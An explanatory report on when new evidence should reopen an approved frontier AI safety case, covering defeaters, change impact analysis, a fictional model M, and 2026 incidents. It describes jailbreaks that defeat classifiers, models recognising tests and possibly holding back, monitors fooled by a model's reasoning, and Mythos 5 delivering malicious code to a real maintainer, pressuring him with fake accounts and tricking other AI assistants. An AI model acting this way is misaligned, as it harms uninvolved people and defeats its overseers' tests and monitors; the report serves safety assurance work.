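# Reopening an AI safety case after deployment: what new evidence should trigger review, suspension or withdrawal

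## What is an approved safety case, and what does it mean to defeat one?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and since about 2024 AI companies and governments have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Someone with authority approves the case, and the system goes into use. Reopening the case means formally reviewing it after approval because new information may have undermined its conclusion. For an AI model, this might be a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards), a mistake in one of the tests, or a discovery about the model's internal workings.

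Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, date the method to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The UK's offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways after fatal accidents. Regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked compliance. With safety cases, they set goals, and the companies that build and run the systems have to show how they meet them. There is little evidence that this works better, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases largely on face validity. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, as the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan found.

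### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, for example that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The scope specifies the exact model and its safeguards, who gets access and how, how long the case holds, and what it assumes, for example that a certain safeguard resists jailbreaks. The developer has the burden of proof, since the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

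A common way to lay out a safety case is as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The top claim is the conclusion, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Sub-claims divide the conclusion into parts that people can check. The evidence is at the bottom and includes test results, expert judgements and reports from red teams (people whose job is to attack the system before real attackers do). The arguments are the explanations of why each level supports the one above it.

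Many steps work only with a further assumption, which goes into the CAE tree as a side-claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Sub-claims about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown each cover part of that time. The times add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, so the paper includes that condition as a side-claim that a reviewer can question.

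AI developers can argue for the top claim in several ways, and three are common:

- In an inability argument, the developer holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to use it for that. The evidence comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, and the developer has to justify both the tests and the threshold that counts as dangerous.
- In a control argument, the developer grants that the model has the ability and holds that safeguards keep it from causing harm. Safeguards include refusal training, limits on access, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous.
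- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants the ability and holds that the model is not inclined to do harm, so that it behaves well even where nothing would stop it.

Buhl and colleagues add a fourth, more speculative kind of argument, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. They considered inability arguments the best established in 2024, but expected them to stop working once a model passes the capability threshold. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards or on the model's dispositions, for which the methods were much less mature. A single safety case can use an inability argument for one risk and a control argument for another.

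### Who approves one

In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a plant. In frontier AI, the developer usually writes the case, reviews it and makes the decision, sometimes with evidence from outside testers. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. They judged safety cases most useful for decisions inside companies. For example, they describe an incident team consulting the case after a jailbreak appears on social media, to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. They also wrote that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, because researchers do not know how to argue robustly that such systems are safe.

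The documents that companies produce are only partly safety cases. System cards, the reports that accompany a new model, arguably contain inability arguments without setting out their structure. In 2024 AISI noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of rules for more dangerous future models, and that Google DeepMind had made a safety case with red-team validation one of its levels of deployment mitigation. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks of its models, serve much the same purpose as a safety case, as do the Model Reports that developers following the EU's Code of Practice submit to the EU's AI Office. So an "approved safety case" in AI often means that a company's leadership released a model based on an argument that nobody had written out in full. Anyone who later wants to know which claim a new finding undermines may first have to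 reconstruct the argument.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The argument in even a complete safety case is what philosophers call defeasible, like most reasoning outside mathematics. Its premises give good reason to accept the conclusion, but further information may require giving up the conclusion even if the premises remain true. In deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when any premise is added, so new information can never remove it. The idea of defeasibility goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory in 1949, when he observed that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of unusual circumstances.

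A defeater is information that counts against a conclusion or against the reasoning behind it. The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which his *Defeasible Reasoning* explains with an example about swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false, though not a conclusive one, since ornithologists can err. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater. It gives no evidence about the color of swans, but it removes the reason to believe something because Herbert says it. Herbert may still be right by luck, but his testimony no longer counts against the original conclusion, which stands again. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, which is a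 reason to investigate one before accepting it.

Suppose a company gives a model a large set of hacking tasks, the model fails them all, and the company concludes that it cannot hack. If a customer then uses the model to break into a bank, the break-in rebuts the claim. If an engineer instead discovers that the test software cut the model off after two minutes, the discovery undercuts the claim. The recorded failures are still accurate, and the model may be unable to hack, but the tests do not show that it is.

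Some writers count a third kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence itself rather than on the inference from it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) lists only two kinds and uses "undercutting" for any case in which the evidence fails to justify the confidence the claim needs. This broader usage suits AI testing, where it is often hard to say whether a flawed test produced bad evidence or good evidence for a different claim.

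Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a formula that makes the difference visible. Evidence *e* has weight for a claim *c* only if it discriminates between *c* and its negation, and one measure of this weight, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not-*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not-*c*)).

In this example, *c* is the claim that "the model cannot hack" and *e* is its failure on the tasks. If the company thinks failure is 90% likely for a model that cannot hack and 10% likely for one that can, the weight is 0.8. Once the company learns that the software would have cut off any model, both probabilities rise to 1 and the weight falls to 0. The break-in at the bank is new evidence that is far more likely if the claim is false, so its weight is close to −1. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting real numbers into the formula in most cases. They value it because it leads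 the reviewer to ask whether the same result would have turned up even if the claim were false.

An undercutting defeater leaves a person undecided, which may be acceptable in ordinary life but not in a safety case, where the burden is on the company to show that the model is safe. If the tests no longer show that the model is harmless, the case no longer supports its release, even though nobody has found any danger. The company may still have good reasons to leave the model running, but it is then accepting a risk that its approved argument does not cover.

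### Making defeaters part of the case

A developer who writes a safety case wants to conclude that the system is safe, and will tend to interpret the evidence in favor of that conclusion. Two methods counter this bias by including doubts in the safety case itself.

The older one is eliminative argumentation. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), took from Francis Bacon the principle that a claim earns confidence only as people remove reasons to doubt it. If they have identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, their confidence is *i*|*n*, which reads "*i* out of *n*" and is neither a fraction nor a probability. Their example concerns the keypad of a medical device. The claim that its markings are unambiguous faces six doubts, and a design review and logs of trial use deal with four, so confidence stands at 4|6. What remains is that the people in the trial,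 or the conditions, may have been unusual. (A red team that does not resemble real attackers raises the same worry.)

Under this scheme, a new doubt discovered after approval changes a case from 6|6 to 6|7, even if none of the earlier work was wrong. But the count treats trivial and fatal doubts alike, so Goodenough and colleagues care less about the ratio than about which doubts remain. They concede that people can always think of more, so at some point somebody has to decide that the list is long enough.

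Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, keeps the positive argument and adds a search for defeaters. It requires a case to be indefeasible, which means that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave some risks in place if they have examined and deliberately accepted them. A case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts its authors do not know about, or when they know of a doubt and have not addressed it.

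*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a defeater affects a case. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any point of the tree, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats that point as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The case stays open until someone investigates. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the writers of the case must change it and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the case stands as before, and the record stays in the file for the next person who has the same worry. An unsupported top claim means that the argument is incomplete, not necessarily that the company should switch the product off.

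Bloomfield and colleagues were thinking of development and assessment, and expected active defeaters to be short-lived. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, note that defeaters keep appearing during audits and maintenance, when the people who wrote the case may have left. They propose a standard card for each defeater, recording who found it and how, which version and component it affects, how severe it is, what risk remains after the fix, and what should prompt another review. They have tried the cards on two case studies so far, so their value in a working company is still uncertain.

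For AI, the best worked attempt is by Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to a cyber misuse case. They found that 95% confidence in a fragment of seven components required about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. If a new finding lowers one of the seven to 90%, confidence in the whole fragment falls to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Confidence would fall less if the safeguards backed each other up. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 practitioners had a good opinion of quantitative methods. The exact percentages probably matter little, but the arithmetic explains how damage to one claim can undermine a conclusion that looked secure.

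### A judgement on the evidence of one date

The approver of a safety case judges the evidence available that day about a particular version of the system. Relying on that judgement later requires another defeasible inference, which Pollock calls temporal projection. If something was true earlier, it is reasonable to believe it is still true until there is reason to think otherwise. This presumption is fairly safe for a bridge. It is less safe for an AI model because, even if the weights stay the same for months, its surroundings change as users build new tools around it and attackers share methods that work.

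Developers can allow for some of this in advance. In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024, the capability tests include a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document, and other researchers go further, proposing a "dynamic safety case" connected to live data. But a margin can't cover surprises, and a control argument is especially vulnerable because people are actively trying to make it false.

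Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers call a model safe to deploy because they have tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. If a safety case rests on testers having found nothing, it loses much of its support when a later tester finds a problem, whereas a case based on design would still have other support. AI developers may not be able to follow this approach fully today. They can choose training data and methods with safety in mind, but they do not understand the resulting model well enough to work out its behaviour from those choices, so the case would still depend heavily on testing.

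### Model M

In a fictional example, a company has trained a model, M, that can help a skilled person find and exploit flaws in software. The company plans to offer M to the public through its own service and keep the weights private. The top claim of its safety case is that the risk of cyber misuse of M is acceptable, and five sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Type of argument | Evidence on the day of approval | Assumption |
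|---|---|---|---|
| A. Testing measured M's abilities correctly | Inability, for the worst attacks | M's results on simulated attacks, with experts trying to get its best performance | M did not hold back, and the tasks resemble real attacks |
| B. Classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests | Control | A red team's attempts to get past them | Later attackers will not be much better than the red team |
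| C. Monitoring catches what gets through | Control | A trial in which staff hid misuse among ordinary traffic | Real misuse looks like the staff's imitation of it |
| D. The company fixes new jailbreaks within days | Control | Repair times for earlier models, and a drill | The company hears about new jailbreaks promptly |
| E. M does not itself attack systems | Trustworthiness | M's conduct in simulated networks | M behaves in use as it does in tests |

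The tests behind claim A indicate that M cannot carry out the most destructive attacks, and the company also uses them to determine what its safeguards have to prevent. B, C and D describe successive lines of defence against people who want to misuse M, and E deals with harm that no user asked for. To support the top claim, these five also need a side-claim that they cover every important route to serious harm. For instance, a thief who copied the weights could run M without the classifiers or the monitoring, so the case also depends on the company's security.

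The company's leadership reads the case, accepts it and releases M. Claim D is based on the assumption that people will jailbreak the model, and the leadership has approved the release on the understanding that repairs will come quickly enough to keep the harm small.

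## Which claims fall when a jailbreak, an evaluation flaw or an interpretability finding appears?

A finding made after M's release may undermine one claim in its safety case or most of them. Safety engineers use change impact analysis to work out which claims are affected. Kelly and McDermid (2001) designed a method for this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Engineers often failed to notice that a change mattered. When they did notice, they struggled to see its knock-on effects because many safety cases left their assumptions unwritten.

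### Tracing the damage

The method has five steps:

1. Recognise the challenge. This can be hard even when the hardware has not changed. For example, train drivers may learn to cancel a warning alarm by reflex because it sounds too often, although the safety case assumes that they heed it.
2. Find the item in the case that the challenge affects, which may be a requirement, a piece of evidence or an assumption.
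3. Trace the effects. Damaged evidence threatens every claim above it. A damaged assumption also threatens all the sub-claims beneath the claim it belongs to.
4. Choose a repair. The engineers can weaken the claim, restrict how people use the system, find new evidence or change the system itself.
5. Rebuild the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence, and check that the repair has not damaged anything else.

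The third step deliberately marks everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it actually affects. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason whenever the engineer judges a claim unaffected, since a wrong judgment can hide the full consequences of the change.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that it responds in under five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and separate timing tests also support the claim. After approval, someone discovers a flaw in the analysis software, which undercuts the 2.7-second figure. The tests still support the five-second claim with some margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker case for now. Kelly and McDermid think it is better to correct the software and run the analysis again. If the new figure is 2.9 seconds, the engineers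 update the 2.7-second claim, and the five-second claim needs no change.

The reactor case survived because it had a safety margin and two independent kinds of evidence. Independence is easy to overestimate because the tree shows which evidence supports which claim but not which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Two AI test results may look separate but come from the same faulty scoring program. Software can help with the tracing, but a later literature review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that companies still did the work by hand and that the published methods flagged more items than a change affected.

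AI developers often have a more basic problem because nobody has stated what evidence would damage the safety case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent three months searching it for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they wrote that it should have explained what observed behaviour would invalidate it, especially since DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

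DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and used tests to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth, only a single change that passed the ordinary controls. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. If severe harm does not require stealth, the stealth tests may be accurate and still not support DeepMind's conclusion. The case would then depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness.

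If several findings arrive at once, a company has to decide which to investigate first. In their paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues suggested ranking defeaters by their possible effect on confidence in the top claim, their effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that they prove correct, and the work needed to resolve them.

### A jailbreak

Claim B in M's safety case is that classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets answers to many different forbidden requests. A narrow jailbreak works for only one prompt or a few.

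Suppose "nearly all" means at least 98%, and attackers send M 1,000 dangerous requests a day. The classifiers normally stop 99% of them, so ten get through, and monitoring catches nine of those ten in time to prevent harm. Then someone finds a jailbreak that works on only one kind of request, which makes up 0.5% of the total. About 15 requests a day now get through, but the classifiers still stop about 98.5%, so claim B stands.

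A universal jailbreak that a tenth of the attackers know has a much larger effect. All 100 of their requests get through, along with nine from everyone else, so the classifiers now stop only 89%. The jailbreak is a rebutting defeater because it shows that claim B is false. The top claim may still hold, because the leadership expected jailbreaks and relied on claims C (monitoring) and D (fast repair) to limit the harm. If monitoring still catches 90%, about 11 requests a day succeed, or 55 over a five-day repair, compared with five without the jailbreak. Whether 55 is tolerable depends on what the requests enable attackers to do.

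The result also depends heavily on monitoring being independent of the classifiers. If the jailbreak fools the monitoring too, so that monitoring catches only half of what gets past the classifiers, about 270 requests succeed in five days. This could easily happen if the company built the classifiers and the monitoring from the same model. An engineer tracing the damage from B should therefore test C against the new jailbreak instead of relying on the pre-release trial.

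Results published in 2026 suggest that B's assumption, that later attackers will not be much better than the red team, is fragile. In January Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks of its defences after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, though testers found narrow ones. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June after a jailbreak report, AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. CNAS attributes part of the change to a stronger attack method that AISI developed in February. The models, defences and testers differed, so the figures do not measure a trend. But a company that approved a model in January because a long red-teaming effort had failed to break it had reason to re-examine its safety case in March,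 even if nobody had yet broken that model.

If outsiders break M in six hours after the company's red team failed for months, the red team's failure was weaker evidence for B than it had seemed. A patch that blocks the jailbreak removes the direct evidence against B but does not restore the value of the original red-teaming. The company would need a new attempt by stronger testers before it could rely on B as it did before.

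A jailbreak is less likely to undermine claim A, which is about M's abilities. If the company tested M with its classifiers switched off, getting around them does not affect the results. But if a jailbreak reveals M doing something it failed to do in the tests, that rebuts A, and the company then has to reconsider what its safeguards need to prevent.

### A flaw in an evaluation

Evaluation flaws mostly undercut claims, because they leave the company unsure of something it thought it had measured. One common flaw is weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the model's best performance, often because they give it too little time or poor tools. AISI's tests of whether models attack uninvolved people during hacking exercises are an example. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver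 malicious code in 8% of its runs. In 153 of the 200 runs, though, the model reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test was due to end, and they warn that longer tests might have produced a higher rate.

Contamination occurs when a test, or something close to it, appears in a model's training data. Training on a test of good conduct will make a model look safer than it is, while training on the answers to a hacking test will make it look more capable than it is, which errs on the safe side because it makes an inability argument harder to sustain. Public disclosure makes contamination more likely. Anthropic has released the full transcript of one serious incident so that others can study it, and future models may be trained on that transcript before a tester presents them with a similar situation.

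Sometimes the test is sound but the company has overstated what it covered. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Three days later it corrected the document to make clear that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. In M's case, a correction like this would undercut claim C. The trial would still support a claim about the component, but the company would need other evidence that the rest of the system works.

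Training errors can undercut claims that no one thought depended on training. Anthropic also disclosed in the April assessment that a technical error had given reward code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and reward code scores the model's work so that training can reinforce what scores well. If the score can depend on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its decisions. In M's case, such an error would not affect the classifiers, but it would weaken C if the monitoring relies on M's reasoning, and E if the company judged M's intentions from that reasoning.

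A flaw of this kind can affect several models, because companies reuse training code, test suites and outside testers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four models, ranging from an early version of Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet although they had been told they were not. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It later scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious.

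Anthropic also admitted that its audits had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This gap undercuts the same claim in the safety case of every model that passed those audits. Similarly, in AISI's later experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to simulate the environments and classify the results for all eight models compared, so a bias in its judgement could distort the results for all eight.

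### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is probably the hardest evaluation flaw to deal with. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, so the test may overstate how often it would attack in reality. If the model instead thinks people are testing its behaviour, it may hold back, and the test will then understate the danger.

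In their experiments, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was such a test. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but were also much more aware of being tested, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

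Suppose M attacks outsiders in 30% of the runs it takes to be real and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in nine runs out of ten, the testers will see attacks in only 3% of runs. Recognising tests also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. If 300 independent runs produce no attacks, a common statistical rule puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But if M recognised the test in 270 of them, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a run is real, and the upper limit on its attack rate in such runs is about 10%.

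Test recognition by M directly undercuts claim E, which assumes that M behaves in use as it does in tests. It also threatens claim A, since a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability could deliberately do badly. Claims B and D are mostly unaffected, since they concern the classifiers and the company's staff.

### A finding about the model's internals

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has. According to the website Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, the rate of such unwritten awareness was about 29%. Measuring it requires interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Researchers look for a pattern in that activity that appears when the model is in a test. Finding this pattern in M would weaken E, because M might be behaving well because it is being tested.

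In a stronger experiment, researchers suppress the pattern while the model takes the same tests. Suppose M attacks in 1% of ordinary runs and in 20% of runs with the pattern suppressed. Suppressing anything inside a model may disturb it, so the researchers also suppress a random pattern to the same degree, and the rate stays at 1%. The result rebuts the assumption that M's good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests. It is also evidence against E itself, though weaker, because no customer will use the altered M. If the rate had stayed at 1% even with the original pattern suppressed, E would have gained some support, though M might still represent tests in a way the researchers missed.

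Anthropic ran an experiment of this type on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. In the model's system card, the company reported that suppressing some of the signals it had found made misbehaviour more common in some tests. It has since been cautious about similar evidence. In the September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements differed from the model's internal state or overstated its confidence.

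In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works. The team saw more promise in tools that translate internal activity into text. These had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

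M's developer therefore should not rest a claim in its safety case on such a tool alone, though the tool may still be good enough to call a claim into question. The developer has the burden of proof, so an unreliable sign that M conceals something is a reason to investigate, while an equally unreliable sign that it conceals nothing adds little support to the safety case. Treating the two differently will produce some false alarms, which the developer can reduce by checking whether the finding predicts how M behaves.

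### The attack during AISI's test of Mythos 5

Events in July 2026 tested a claim like E. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

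The incident gives no evidence about classifiers, because AISI had turned them off. It appears to rebut the claim that the model does not attack uninvolved people, unless Mythos 5 had good reason to think they were part of the exercise. It had referred to them as "personas". When AISI disclosed the incident in August, its researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

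Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

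They also examined Mythos 5's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and found many of them invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid reason they recorded favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they could not confirm this without access to Anthropic's training data.

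Anthropic's view of the separate incidents at its testing partner changed in a similar way. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation after running its own replays, and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. In Pollock's terms, the replays defeated the explanation that had defeated the evidence of misbehaviour, so that evidence counted again. In October Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty".

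Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight Anthropic and OpenAI models on them to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
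| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column changes how a reviewer should read the others. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning suggests that it mostly stopped because it could not see how to succeed. Its score therefore supports an inability argument better than a trustworthiness argument, and might not hold if the model had better tools.

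If M had behaved as Mythos 5 did, claim E would be false as written. The company could try to defend a narrower claim, such as "M does not attack outsiders in ordinary use". Anthropic similarly argues, about the incidents at its partner, that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the evidence for it would have to come from ordinary use, and the experiments described here covered only hacking exercises.

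### Anthropic's low-risk claim and METR's review

Anthropic's actual argument differs from M's, so the incident damages different claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims, among other things, that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model not acting as its developers intend) is low, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's defences would probably prevent a catastrophe. It does not claim that the company's models never misbehave.

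An attack on one software project during a hacking exercise does not rebut any of these claims, but it undercuts some of their support. The report's case that hidden misalignment is unlikely rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models, yet Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this severe. The incidents also bear on the claim about defences. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents at its partner and found that those which read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied closely. The incidents therefore weaken the claims most for Anthropic's internal use and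 testing of models, where safeguards may be off, and less for the products it sells.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

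The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Within those limits, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but their objection is an undercutting defeater for most of its reasoning. The conclusion then rests mainly on an inability argument instead of a trustworthiness and control argument, as if the reactor engineers had lost their analysis and had only the timing tests.

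A model's inability to cause serious harm is a poor long-term basis for a safety case when the developer's business is to make its models more capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reported that when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it called the model its best-aligned so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The limits on what models can do may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

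## What happened when a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards and the US government restricted access to it. The model returned on 1 July. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The people involved still disagree about whether the researchers' finding was serious.

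### The launch claims

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic relied on a control argument that safeguards would keep users from the model's dangerous hacking abilities.

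In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that an attacker who got slightly past this "safety margin" would still be some way from anything dangerous. Fable 5 also had refusal training and monitoring for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks.

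Anthropic supported these claims mainly with red-teaming. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

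A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but what they reported is not public.

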